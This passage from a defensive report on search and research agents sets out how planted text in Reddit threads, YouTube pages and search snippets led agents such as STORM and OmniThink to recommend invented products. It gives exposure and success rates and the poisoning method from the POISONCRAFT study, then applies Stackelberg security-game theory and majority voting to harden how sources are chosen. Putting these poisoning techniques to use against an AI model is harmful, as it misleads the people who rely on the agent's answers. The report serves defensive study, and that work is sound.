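The study started with questions on topics where people often rely on advice from strangers and where manipulation could be profitable, such as restaurants, dating apps, cryptocurrency and cancelling a subscription. A language model reworded each question ten ways. The study used 176 of the resulting 4,334 questions, in 11 topic groups of 11 to 33 questions each. It ran them through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google results and GPT-4o-mini.

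User-editable pages made up 16.7% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of these pages were on Reddit. The researchers counted every page on eight platforms as user-editable, including YouTube and Medium, where an outsider can usually comment on somebody else's work but not change it. They also left out smaller forums, so the true share could be higher or lower.

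A page counted as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in the same group. STORM had recurring user-editable pages in all 11 groups, and each of the other two agents had them in 10. A page that appears for only two questions out of 33 isn't much use to an attacker, but some pages recurred far more often. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1.0.

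The number of recurring user-editable pages varied widely by topic. For questions about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service, STORM had 48, Co-STORM had 20 and OmniThink had 8. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the three agents had one between them, possibly because official health sites dominate the results. STORM and Co-STORM also shared 37 recurring pages, so an attacker could reach users of both with one edit.

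### The simulated attack

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack without putting false information on the web by intercepting the agents' searches. Their software passed the search engine's real results to the agent, first adding the attacker's text to the target page's entry if that page was among them. Otherwise, the software left the results unchanged, so the attack still depended on the agent finding the page by itself. Any designer who controls an agent's search tool can run the same test.

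For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-editable page that had appeared most often in the clean runs. They then edited its search snippet to recommend something that doesn't exist, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca or a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. The added text was about 13 words, roughly half the length of a typical snippet.

They recorded whether the agent received the altered snippet (exposure), whether its report cited the page, and whether its report mentioned the invented name.

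| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, share of all runs | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Page cited, share of all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Name mentioned, share of exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Name mentioned, share of all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the attack's overall success rate, which is exposure multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. Exposure corresponds to f in the earlier formula. The mention rate among exposed runs is only a rough stand-in for b, the chance that the agent accepts the claim, because a report can mention a restaurant without recommending it above the others.

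People often confuse these numbers. The paper's abstract states that 38–51% of reports cited the attacker's content, but those are the mention rates among exposed runs. Luo and colleagues repeat the error in their survey of the field. Triedman gave Indicator a success rate of 20 to 40%, which matches the overall mention rate. A designer comparing an agent with these results should use the overall mention rate to measure the whole attack, and the exposure rate to measure how predictable the search is.

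The percentages also seem to leave out some of the 176 questions. STORM's figures match 109 exposures in 143 runs, and 143 questions remain without the two supplement groups, which had almost no recurring pages to attack. Co-STORM's figures match 77 exposures in 127 runs. If all the missing questions counted as unexposed, exposure would fall to 62% for STORM and 44% for Co-STORM.

The researchers also altered the three most common pages for each topic, which raised exposure to 66.1% for Co-STORM, 87.5% for STORM and 78.7% for OmniThink. These figures are close to top-3 coverage, but the true values could be higher because the researchers chose pages by how often each one recurred, not by which three worked best together. Co-STORM gained little from the extra pages, perhaps because they tended to appear in the same runs as the first one.

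More exposure didn't always make the attack more successful. When the attacker altered every result from a single Reddit community or forum, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its overall mention rate was 20.0%, slightly below the 21.7% for a single page. OmniThink passes only the three most relevant passages to each section of its report, which probably filters out some of the planted text. Co-STORM, by contrast, added the altered snippet to its notes every time it received it.

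The agents were also fooled less often on some subjects than on others. In exposed runs, STORM always mentioned the invented roadside-assistance company but never mentioned the invented cryptocurrency. But each of these results comes from a small number of runs. On the Xfinity questions, Co-STORM mentioned the invented service in 41.2% of exposed runs in the main test and 72.2% in a separate test of text length, although the planted text was about 13 words long in both.

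Adding text directly to a snippet gives the attacker an advantage, because someone who comments on a real thread can't be sure the search engine will include the comment in its summary. The researchers therefore also tested the agents on complete Reddit threads. They added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic, the part an agent is most likely to cut off. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The overall mention rate was 18.8% for Co-STORM, 30.7% for STORM and 18.3% for OmniThink. Among exposed runs, the rates were 52.5%, 40.6% and 29.7%, respectively, so surrounding the false claim with much more genuine text gave only modest protection.

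After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their pages. Zhang and colleagues responded by testing Co-STORM on 460 questions based on real posts from such communities. The agent received the altered snippet in 99 runs (21.5%) and mentioned the invented supplement in 46 of those (46.5%), or 10% of all runs. The mention rate among exposed runs was close to the 50.6% in the main test, so the attack did worse mainly because the agent encountered the planted text less often. The questions were more varied than the reworded ones in the main test, which suggests that tests based on reworded questions can exaggerate how much of a topic one page reaches.

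### Commercial agents and other gaps

Zhang and colleagues couldn't intercept searches inside commercial products, so they counted citations in those products' finished reports. Of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to user-editable pages, compared with 3 of 748 (0.4%) for OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini also cited some pages repeatedly, including one YouTube video that it cited 19 times across the 33 questions about Xfinity.

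The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's agent is safer, because the agent cited only about four sources per report, compared with 29 for Gemini, and may have read user-editable pages without citing them. OpenAI's current search tool can return a list of the addresses it consulted, which a customer could check for uncited pages.

Nobody has yet tested this kind of attack on a commercial research agent by poisoning its sources and following the effect through to the answer. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences and found no such test of any commercial product. The experiment with invented stories about the Singapore Airshow and similar subjects comes close, but the planted page had no competition on those topics.

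GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it came out in 2024, and a stronger model might be more suspicious of an unknown cryptocurrency. That would lower the mention rate among exposed runs. Using a stronger model would change exposure less, because exposure depends heavily on the search engine, though the model may also write different queries. The choice of topics matters more for exposure, since the researchers picked subjects on which agents were likely to retrieve user-editable pages. An agent answering tax law questions could have much lower figures.

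The study also didn't test how long a page keeps its place in the results or how long moderators would leave the planted text up. OmniThink found the same video for all 11 vacuum-cleaner questions in the clean runs, but the paper lists no exposures for that group in the attack. The search results may have changed in between, or the attack runs may be missing. Either way, a designer should repeat the measurement regularly.

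### Why answers rarely repeat but the same names keep coming up

Marketing firms also run the same questions repeatedly to find out how often AI products recommend their clients. Several sell tracking tools or advice, so they have a commercial interest in the results. Their findings seem to contradict the WARP study, because hardly anything repeats exactly.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a test by SparkToro and Gumshoe, in which volunteers ran 12 prompts a total of 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. ChatGPT and Google each gave the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. In another part of the test, 142 people wrote their own prompts asking for headphones for a travelling relative. Almost no two prompts looked alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers.

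The queries that the products send in the background follow the same pattern. For *The Proof*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive ran one prompt 30 times in ChatGPT 5.5, asking which agencies were leading the conversation on AI search. The background queries barely overlapped, but the same two consultants appeared in half of the answers. Some of the queries included a consultant's name. In another Seer Interactive test, only eight exact queries appeared in every run, although the themes were much more consistent.

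Some of the variation in wording is predictable. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the tracking company Peec AI collected 5 million background queries in April 2026. The words that ChatGPT most often added to what users had typed were "best", "what" and "reviews", in that order. Grok was even more predictable, with Reddit featuring in the background queries of 10.5% of its chats. In nine out of ten of those chats, Grok restricted a search to Reddit. An attacker who wants to mislead Grok about consumer products can therefore guess that Reddit is a good place to post.

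Exact repeats of a list can be rare even when anyone could guess that a particular name will probably appear. Suppose ten well-known headphone brands each appear in two-thirds of answers, independently of the others. Two answers agree about a given brand if both include it (probability 4/9) or both leave it out (1/9), which makes 5/9. They agree about all ten, and so give the same list, with probability (5/9)¹⁰, or about 0.3%.

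Academic data show the same pattern. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that at most 0.062% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had identical text, but the two answers shared 60% of their items on average and named the same first item 68% of the time.

Brands are only indirect evidence about pages, however. A product might recommend Bose because of what its model learned in training, or because hundreds of pages mention the company. An attacker who edits one of those pages would achieve little. Schulte and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by looking at sources. They put 32 German-language questions to four AI search products and found that two answers to the same question within a day shared only 32% to 43% of their sources on average. Yet a few websites received most of the citations. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site gets an equal share and close to 1 when one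 site gets nearly everything, averaged 0.715. (One of the researchers is affiliated with the company Aurora Intelligence.) These figures are for whole websites, so they don't show how predictably a product cites a particular page on a site like Reddit, which has millions of pages.

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) report the result that looks worst for an attacker. They gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The median overlap between the sources cited in two reports was just over 0.01 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined.

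But the reports cited a median of 79 addresses each. If two reports cite 79 pages each and share two, the index is 2 / (79 + 79 − 2), or about 0.013. An average overlap that low could mean that the same two pages appear in all ten reports, so an attacker who edited either one would reach every run. It could equally mean that each pair of reports shares a different two pages, which would leave the attacker with no good target. A designer has to compute top-k coverage from the log to tell these cases apart. Pykälä and Kaski also tested only one prompt.

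## Computing how often to consult each source: the Stackelberg model

After a coverage test shows which pages an agent keeps returning to, the designer must decide how often the agent should consult each source, given that attackers may work out those frequencies. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a standard way to calculate them. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in 2007 to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols.

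### Mixed strategies, commitment and best responses

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices. Playing the same move every time is called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy means choosing at random with fixed, deliberately chosen probabilities. A player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability can announce those odds in advance without giving the opponent an advantage, because the opponent still doesn't know which move is coming.

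A best response is the move that does best against the other side's strategy. If one player always plays rock, the other's best response is paper. If the first player instead picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, all three responses do equally well, so the opponent gains nothing by knowing the strategy.

In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, observes and responds, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where players move at the same time. The textbook case is a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. The designer of a search agent is the leader, because the policy is already in the software when the attacker decides what to poison.

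The attacker may know the probabilities but must not see the draw before choosing which source to poison. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that committing to a mixed strategy is different from picking a pure strategy at random and committing to that, because in the second case the follower would see which strategy was picked. Suppose the purchasing agent drew one source on the first of each month and used it for every supplier that month. The first rejection letter would reveal the source, and a dishonest supplier could poison it before applying. The agent therefore needs a new draw for each supplier, made after the attacker has chosen.

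### The best mixture of three sources

The purchasing agent reads A (right 95% of the time), B (90%) or C (80%), and as before the attacker can poison any one of them. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent reads source i, and let qᵢ be that source's accuracy when it hasn't been poisoned.

With no attack, the agent's accuracy is Σ pᵢqᵢ. Poisoning a source wipes out that source's contribution to the sum, so a well-informed attacker picks the source with the largest pᵢqᵢ. The designer therefore chooses the probabilities to maximise

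V = Σ pᵢqᵢ − max pᵢqᵢ

If the agent always reads the same source, V is zero.

Now suppose the agent uses all three, but A contributes more than B or C. The attacker poisons A, which wastes every visit to A, so moving some visits elsewhere raises V. In this example the designer can keep gaining by evening things out until all three sources contribute the same amount, c. That means pᵢ = c/qᵢ, and since the probabilities must add up to 1,

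c = 1 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.90 + 1/0.80) ≈ 0.293

The agent should read A for 30.8% of suppliers, B for 32.5% and C for 36.6% (the total is not exactly 100% because of rounding). Each source then contributes 29.3 percentage points of accuracy. The attacker removes one source, and with the other two the agent is right 58.6% of the time.

| Policy | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
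| Always A | 95.0% | 0% |
| A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | 92.0% | 35.0% |
| A 48.6%, B 51.4% | 92.4% | 46.2% |
| One third each | 88.3% | 56.7% |
| A 30.8%, B 32.5%, C 36.6% | 87.9% | 58.6% |

The optimum beats an even draw by only two points, so a designer with rough estimates of three similar sources can give each a third of the visits and lose very little. Favouring the best source loses much more. The mixture of A and B beats the 60/30/10 policy both with and without an attack.

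Still, 58.6% isn't good, since a coin toss would get half of all approve-or-reject decisions right. An agent that can read several sources per supplier and compare them can do better.

### Why the agent reads its best source least often

The agent should read source A least often, even though A is the most accurate. If it consults every source equally often, poisoning A lowers the agent's accuracy by 31.7 points and poisoning C lowers it by only 26.7, so A is the better target. Moving some visits from A to C makes A less worth poisoning, and the best mixture makes all the sources equally good targets.

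This result depends on all three sources being equally easy to poison and equally convincing once poisoned. Suppose A accepts reviews only from customers who can prove a purchase, so a planted review in A convinces the agent half the time (b = 0.5 for A). Assume that otherwise the agent judges the supplier as well as it would have from the untampered page. The designer should now make pᵢqᵢbᵢ equal across the sources. The agent then reads A for 47% of suppliers, more than either of the others, and its accuracy under attack rises to 67%.

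The same calculation shows whether another source is worth adding. The agent's accuracy under attack is already 58.6%, so a fourth source that is just as easy to poison helps only if its accuracy without tampering is higher than that. One that is right 70% of the time raises accuracy under attack to 62.0%. Adding a source just for variety can make the agent easier to fool, since one that is right 50% of the time would lower accuracy under attack to 55.4% if the designer evened out all four.

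### How common attacks have to be

Most suppliers aren't attackers, and with those suppliers the mixture is less accurate than always reading A. If a share s of suppliers attack, always reading A gives an average accuracy of 0.95 × (1 − s), and the three-source mixture gives 0.879 − 0.293s. The mixture is more accurate once s exceeds about 11%.

The designer can also use a mixture of A and B. This mixture beats A alone once 5.3% of suppliers attack, and it remains the best policy until the share reaches 26.9%. Including C is worthwhile only above that share.

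If one in every 100 suppliers is an attacker, always reading A gives about 94 correct verdicts per 100 suppliers, and the three-source mixture gives between 87 and 88. With the mixture, the company would make about seven more mistakes on honest suppliers but have a 58.6% chance of judging the attacker correctly. The mixture breaks even when a mistake about the attacker costs the company 12 times as much as a mistake about an honest supplier, and it is the better choice when the attacker mistake costs more than that.

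The share of attackers probably depends on the policy, although such calculations treat it as fixed. A dishonest supplier has a 5% chance of getting past A by luck, and poisoning A raises that to 100%. If approval is worth £10,000, the supplier would pay up to £9,500 to poison a source that the agent always reads. Against the three-source mixture, poisoning one source raises the chance of approval by 29.3 points, which is worth £2,930. An attack that costs £5,000 would therefore be profitable only against the first policy. This means that a low attack rate measured while the agent is randomising doesn't show that it could safely stop randomising.

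### A source the attacker cannot poison

If C is instead a database that no outsider can edit, reading C every time beats every mixture, even though anyone can predict it. An agent that always reads C is right 80% of the time, whether or not anyone attacks. Under attack, visits to A and B give the right answer at most 46.2% of the time on average, so using them for even a few suppliers lowers overall accuracy.

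Consulting a source predictably is harmless if the attacker can't change it. A designer should therefore find out who can change each source before working out any probabilities. Even a mediocre protected source beats the mixture of three poisonable ones if it is right more than 58.6% of the time.

Using the protected source, C, still lowers accuracy when there is no attack. If a tenth of suppliers attack, the mixture of A and B averages 87.8% accuracy, compared with 80% for C. C becomes the best choice only when more than 26.9% attack or when mistakes about attackers are especially harmful. It can also be hard to confirm that a source is protected. Firms often file their own entries in company registers, for example, and a trusted website's domain may have a new owner.

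### When the designer can publish the probabilities

In the purchasing example, the company wants a correct verdict and the attacker wants a wrong one. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the result of such a game is the same whichever side has to reveal its mixed strategy first.

The attacker's side of the example shows why. Suppose the attacker also randomises, poisoning A with probability 38.3%, B with 34.9% and C with 26.8%. If the agent reads A, it finds an untampered page 61.7% of the time and is then right 95% of the time, so it is right 58.6% of the time overall. Reading B or C gives the same figure. The designer can guarantee 58.6% whatever the attacker does, but no more, because an attacker who poisons at these rates holds the agent to that figure however it chooses its sources.

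Game theorists have separate names for the ways of reaching this number. The designer's maximin strategy gives the highest guaranteed result. The attacker's minimax strategy minimizes the best result the designer can get. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, and neither could do better by changing alone. Conitzer explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, the Stackelberg mixed strategies are the same as the maximin strategies and the Nash strategies. The designer of the purchasing agent could therefore publish the probabilities without lowering the guaranteed 58.6%.

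### When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed

Many attackers care about things the designer doesn't, such as the cost of the attack. Suppose poisoning A costs the dishonest supplier 30% of what approval is worth to it, while poisoning B or C is free. The company doesn't care what the supplier spends, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Conitzer describes a method for solving such games that appeared in his 2006 paper with Tuomas Sandholm and in later work by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. For each move the attacker could make, the designer finds the best mixture that would lead the attacker to make that move, then picks the best of these mixtures. Finding each mixture means solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In the purchasing example, the best result is 40% accuracy if the designer steers the attacker to A, and 70% if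 to B or C.

To reach 70% accuracy, the agent reads A for about 53% of suppliers, B for 22% and C for 25%. It can read A more often because the cost of poisoning A deters the attacker. But at exactly these probabilities the attacker is indifferent between the three targets, and if it picks A, accuracy drops to 40%. The 70% figure relies on the standard assumption that the follower (the attacker) breaks ties in favour of the leader (the agent). A designer should therefore have the agent read A slightly less often, so that B or C is clearly the better target for the attacker.

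Commitment can also be valuable in itself. In a small game that Conitzer uses, the leader's first option always gives the leader one point more than the second, whatever the follower does. A leader who can't commit will take the first option, the follower will plan for that, and the leader gets 1 point. If the leader commits to the second option, the follower's best response changes and the leader gets 2. Committing to a mixture that chooses the second option slightly more than half the time gives the leader almost 2.5. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those in Nash equilibrium. In theory, therefore, a designer who can choose the best mixture loses nothing by committing to it.

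A designer may not know whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied this problem for security games, in which a defender with limited resources guards some of a set of targets and an attacker picks one to strike. They proved that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy whenever a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The defender can then use the same mixture whether or not the attacker is watching.

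Without that condition, the two strategies can differ greatly. In one of their examples, a single guard must protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An attack on target 1 does the defender little harm, while an attack on target 2 is serious. If the defender commits to guarding the first pair exactly half the time, target 1 stays just attractive enough to draw the attack, and the defender scores 9.5. A defender who can't commit will guard that pair all the time. The attacker expects this and strikes target 2, and the defender scores −2. In their experiments with randomly generated games, such differences were extremely rare when the attacker could strike only one target, but fairly common when the attacker could strike several.

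### Security games at airports and in ports

Before 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport set up one vehicle checkpoint a day, kept it in place all day, and rotated through the possible locations in a fixed order, so anyone who recorded the locations for long enough could predict the next one. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that since August 2007 has randomised the checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. ARMOR solves a Stackelberg game with several types of attacker and uses the resulting probabilities to draw each schedule, which officers can override.

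The US Federal Air Marshals Service uses a related program, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to flights, and the Coast Guard has one called PROTECT for harbour patrols. The marshals' problem is harder to solve because each marshal has to fly a tour that ends where it began. It also doesn't meet the condition in Korzhyk and colleagues' theorem, since a marshal can't easily guard only one leg of a tour.

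ARMOR has the most detailed published evaluation. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, calculated that three dog units on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six units whose patrols were uniformly random. The calculation assumes that attackers have the preferences specified in the model, which favours a schedule optimised for that model. In the three-source example, the optimum barely beats an even draw because the targets are nearly equal in value. Airport terminals differ much more in how many people an attack could harm, so even coverage wastes more of the patrols.

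The researchers also tested the idea on volunteers, who played a game in which they tried to steal pirates' treasure and were paid according to their success. ARMOR's strategy beat the uniform one in every version of the game, from those that showed players nothing of the defence to those that showed them the exact probabilities. This is better evidence than the calculation, though volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like terrorists.

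The evidence from the airport is weaker. Taylor and colleagues list seven checkpoint stops that found firearms in January 2009, but they had no comparable figures from before ARMOR. A larger budget had also paid for more checkpoints, which would have found more guns under any schedule. Nobody had measured how many attackers the system deterred, or what it cost.

The table shows later estimates of the value of all three systems, in 2017 dollars. They come from CREATE (2023), a research centre on the economics of terrorism at the University of Southern California.

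| System | User | Cost | Median net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Air marshals | $1.75 million | $529.8 million | $303.70 |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | $51.00 |
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | $28.40 |

These are estimates of attacks that didn't happen. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, acknowledge large uncertainties about how much such projects reduce risk, and their method of valuing improvements assumes rationality. CREATE also isn't neutral, since it channelled the government funding for Taylor and colleagues' evaluation of ARMOR.

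A more modest claim has better support. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that during testing in Boston, PROTECT eliminated the patterns that had been common in patrol schedules and sent more patrols to high-value sites. An outsider can check whether a patrol schedule has a pattern, and can do the same for a search agent's choice of sources.

### Where the comparison with guards breaks down

A search agent wants to avoid the source an attacker has targeted, whereas police want to be where the attacker strikes. The agent's problem is closer to an ambush game, in which a traveller picks a route and an opponent lies in wait on one of the possible routes. The mathematics of guarding partly carries over if a source counts as guarded when the agent doesn't read it. An agent that reads one of three sources then guards the other two.

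However, extra resources then have the opposite effect. A second patrol helps the police by making them more likely to encounter the attacker, but reading a second source makes the agent more likely to read the planted page, and helps only if the agent compares what the two sources say.

The payoffs also differ. In a standard security game, they depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether anyone was guarding it. In search, they also depend on which source the agent uses when it avoids the poisoned page, because C gives a worse answer than B. A designer therefore can't simply apply theorems about security games to search. The purchasing example doesn't need them, because von Neumann's theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game.

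This kind of attacker also loses much less by failing. Someone caught by a police patrol with a car full of weapons goes to prison, while someone whose fake review goes unread loses only the money spent on it, and the review is still there the next time the agent draws a source.

### Testing the assumptions

Zhu (2025) argues in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* that full rationality, perfect knowledge and unchanging payoffs are becoming untenable assumptions in cybersecurity. All three matter to a search agent, but some do more damage than others when they fail.

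The designer may have the payoffs wrong. ARMOR's payoffs came from interviews with security experts, and Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes to such numbers can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule. But when they quadrupled the assumed harm from a successful attack, the strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two.

A robust version of the model uses the worst plausible figures instead of the best estimates. Suppose the designer is confident only that A, B and C are right at least 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. With the best mixture for those figures, the agent is right at least 49.7% of the time under attack, compared with 48.0% for the original mixture, so an error in the accuracy figures does little harm here. Wrongly believing that nobody can edit a source is far worse, because an agent that always reads that source is never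 right once an attacker edits it.

The attacker may have only a rough idea of how often the agent reads each source, for example from seeing five rejection letters. In a zero-sum game this can't hurt the designer, because the 58.6% is guaranteed whichever source the attacker targets. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) includes a zero-sum example in which the leader does better when the follower has seen only a limited number of moves. In another of its examples, the advantage of commitment disappears completely. The attacker's uncertainty can also hurt the designer in the version of the purchasing game with attack costs, where the 70% depends on the attacker seeing that A is a slightly worse target. An attacker who misjudges the odds may poison A and cut accuracy to 40%.

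An attacker may also see only part of what the agent does. The company's letters might name the website the agent used but not the page. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) analyses leaders who can build a reputation only for the differences the follower can observe. By that logic, the designer can't expect to influence the attacker's choice of page through a policy the attacker never sees.

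If the attacker can poison two of the three sources, the best mixture is right only 29.3% of the time, and it is never right if the attacker can poison all three. This problem arises only when one attacker has a bigger budget or several attackers want the same false answer. Several dishonest suppliers who each plant reviews of their own firm don't cause it, because each verdict depends only on the reviews of the firm in question.

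Finally, attackers make mistakes. *PROTECT*, a paper on the Coast Guard's system, replaces the perfectly rational attacker with a quantal response model, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. A parameter sets how strongly they favour better targets, from picking at random to always picking the best.

A designer who expects careless attackers can have the agent favor the more accurate sources. If the attacker picks one of the three at random, an agent that always reads A is right 63.3% of the time (0.95 × 2/3), compared with 58.6% for the mixture. But a competent attacker would attack A every time, and the agent would never be right. The designer would be risking 58.6 percentage points to gain 4.7, and should first get good data on real attackers. The Coast Guard had reason to model human error, but attackers can now have an AI system run the reconnaissance, and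 it may make fewer mistakes.

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using security games to protect AI systems. The team includes Milind Tambe, who worked on ARMOR. They suggest using these games to decide which training data to audit, which areas human reviewers should test most heavily, and which model should handle each task. They also argue that it is cautious to assume the attacker is watching, because a policy that survives partial leaks will probably hold up in milder conditions.

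The proposal contains no experiments, and none of its three uses concerns an agent's choice of sources. Among the unsolved problems, Kim and colleagues list estimating payoffs and handling tasks so open-ended that the targets are hard to identify. A search agent on the open web has the same difficulty. The purchasing example has three sources with known accuracies, but a real agent may choose among thousands of pages whose accuracy nobody has measured.

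## Choosing what to randomise, and cross-checking what comes back

Even without exact probabilities, the designer has to decide which parts of the search to randomise and how the agent should use the pages it retrieves. How the agent combines those pages often matters more than how it picks them.

### What each kind of randomness hides

| What the agent varies | What the attacker can no longer forecast | What the attacker can still forecast |
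|---|---|---|
| Query wording | The exact query | The pages that most wordings bring up |
| Search engine or index | Which ranking the agent sees | Pages that rank well everywhere |
| Depth in the ranking | Whether the agent stops at the top few results | The set of pages within reach |
| Pages opened | Which pages the agent reads in full | The snippets, if the agent reads them all |
| Order of reading | What comes first, and what gets cut for lack of room | The set of pages |
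| Time of visit | When to make a short-lived edit | Pages where false text stays up |

Rewording the query is the easiest of these to add and probably the weakest. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called a retriever fetches passages from a document store and a language model answers from them. The attacker plants documents that tell the model to recommend a particular website. Each document also contains common words and a string of text optimised to make the retriever select it. The attacker never sees the users' questions, so they optimise against a sample of similar ones.

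As a defence, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each question, and the system searched with one of them, chosen at random. The table shows how often the model recommended the attacker's website, for two retrievers and two standard sets of questions.

| Retriever and question set | No defence | Random rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 33.2% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 96.4% | 96.4% |
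| SimCSE, Natural Questions | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| SimCSE, HotpotQA | 68.4% | 54.6% |

The small rise with Contriever could be chance. The drops with SimCSE are too large to be chance, but most of the attacks still worked. An attacker who has prepared for a whole family of questions has already prepared for most ways of wording each one.

Changing the retriever made much more difference. Documents optimised for Contriever appeared in its top 50 results for 69% of the questions in the Natural Questions test, but in SimCSE's for only 5% and in those of three OpenAI retrievers for 3% to 5%. Even so, using SimCSE every time would be safer than choosing at random between it and Contriever. With an even chance of each, documents built for Contriever would reach 37% of searches, but an attacker who planted documents for both retrievers would reach at least 55%. Using only SimCSE would limit the attacker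 to about 42%.

The benefit is probably smaller on the web, where a plausible forum post can rank well on several search engines without any optimised text. How an agent searches also affects what it finds. Zhang and colleagues found that any two of the three research agents in the WARP study shared only 13% to 20% of their recurring user-editable pages, even though all three used Google results. As with citations, every agent can still retrieve the same few pages when overlap is low.

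Reading more search results brings in more planted text. In the POISONCRAFT tests with Contriever, the share of Natural Questions searches that returned a planted document rose from 38% with five results to 57% with twenty. GPT-4o-mini recommended the attacker's site about 32% of the time at either depth, perhaps because the extra legitimate passages diluted the planted ones. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 38% to 56%. The deeper results are therefore more useful as a larger pool to sample from. The agent can draw five pages at random from the top twenty instead of reading all twenty or always taking the top five.

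Randomising which pages the agent opens lowers the chance that it reads the poisoned one, but only if it can't read a page's text without opening it. WARP's main attack worked through search snippets, which the agents received without opening anything. A designer can prevent this with a search tool that returns only titles, addresses and dates, like the one Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for their tests in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. However, an attacker can still put a claim in the title of a page they own.

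Reading order matters less, since Chen and colleagues and the Salesforce team both found that the position of planted evidence made little difference. It can matter for an agent like Co-STORM, which keeps only 1,000 words of search results per turn. Visiting pages at random times protects against edits that somebody soon removes, as the Wikipedia example showed, but not against a fake review that stays up for a year.

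### Reading several sources and taking a vote

The purchasing agent has so far read one source per supplier. If it can read A, B and C every time and go with the majority, it doesn't need to randomise. Assuming the three sources make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 96.7% of the time with no attack, slightly better than A alone. If an attacker poisons A, the agent needs both B and C to be right, which happens 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of the time. Poisoning B or C does less damage, so the vote guarantees 72%, compared with 58.6% for the best random choice of a single source.

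But if the attacker can poison two of the three, the vote is wrong every time, while the single-source mixture is still right 29.3% of the time. A fixed panel of sources is safe only if the attacker can't poison most of it.

Randomness is useful when there are more sources than the agent can read. Suppose 20 sources cover a supplier, the attacker can poison any four, and the agent reads five and takes a vote. If the five are fixed and known, the attacker poisons three or four of them and always wins. If the agent draws its five at random after the attacker has acted, the chance that at least three are poisoned is

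[C(4,3) × C(16,2) + C(4,4) × C(16,1)] / C(20,5) = 496 / 15,504 ≈ 3.2%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Sources drawn from 20, with 4 poisoned | At least one is poisoned | Most are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 3.2% |
| 7 | 85.2% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 93.2% | 0% |

The middle column shows the risk of being fooled for an agent that repeats any striking claim, and the right-hand column shows it for an agent that counts votes. Going from one source to five more than triples the first agent's risk and cuts the second agent's to about a sixth.

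An honest majority can still be wrong. If each honest source is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a vote of five is right about 88% of the time under this attack, compared with 72% for a single random source. Without an attack, the figures are 99% and 90%. When nobody is attacking, drawing one source at random usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but voting can improve it.

### Answering from each source separately

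An agent that pastes five pages into one prompt and asks for a verdict hasn't taken a vote. One confident page can sway the model's reading of all the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a remedy they call isolate-then-aggregate. Their system, RobustRAG, works as follows:

1. It splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, which can be as small as one passage each.
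2. The language model answers the question once per group, without seeing the other groups.
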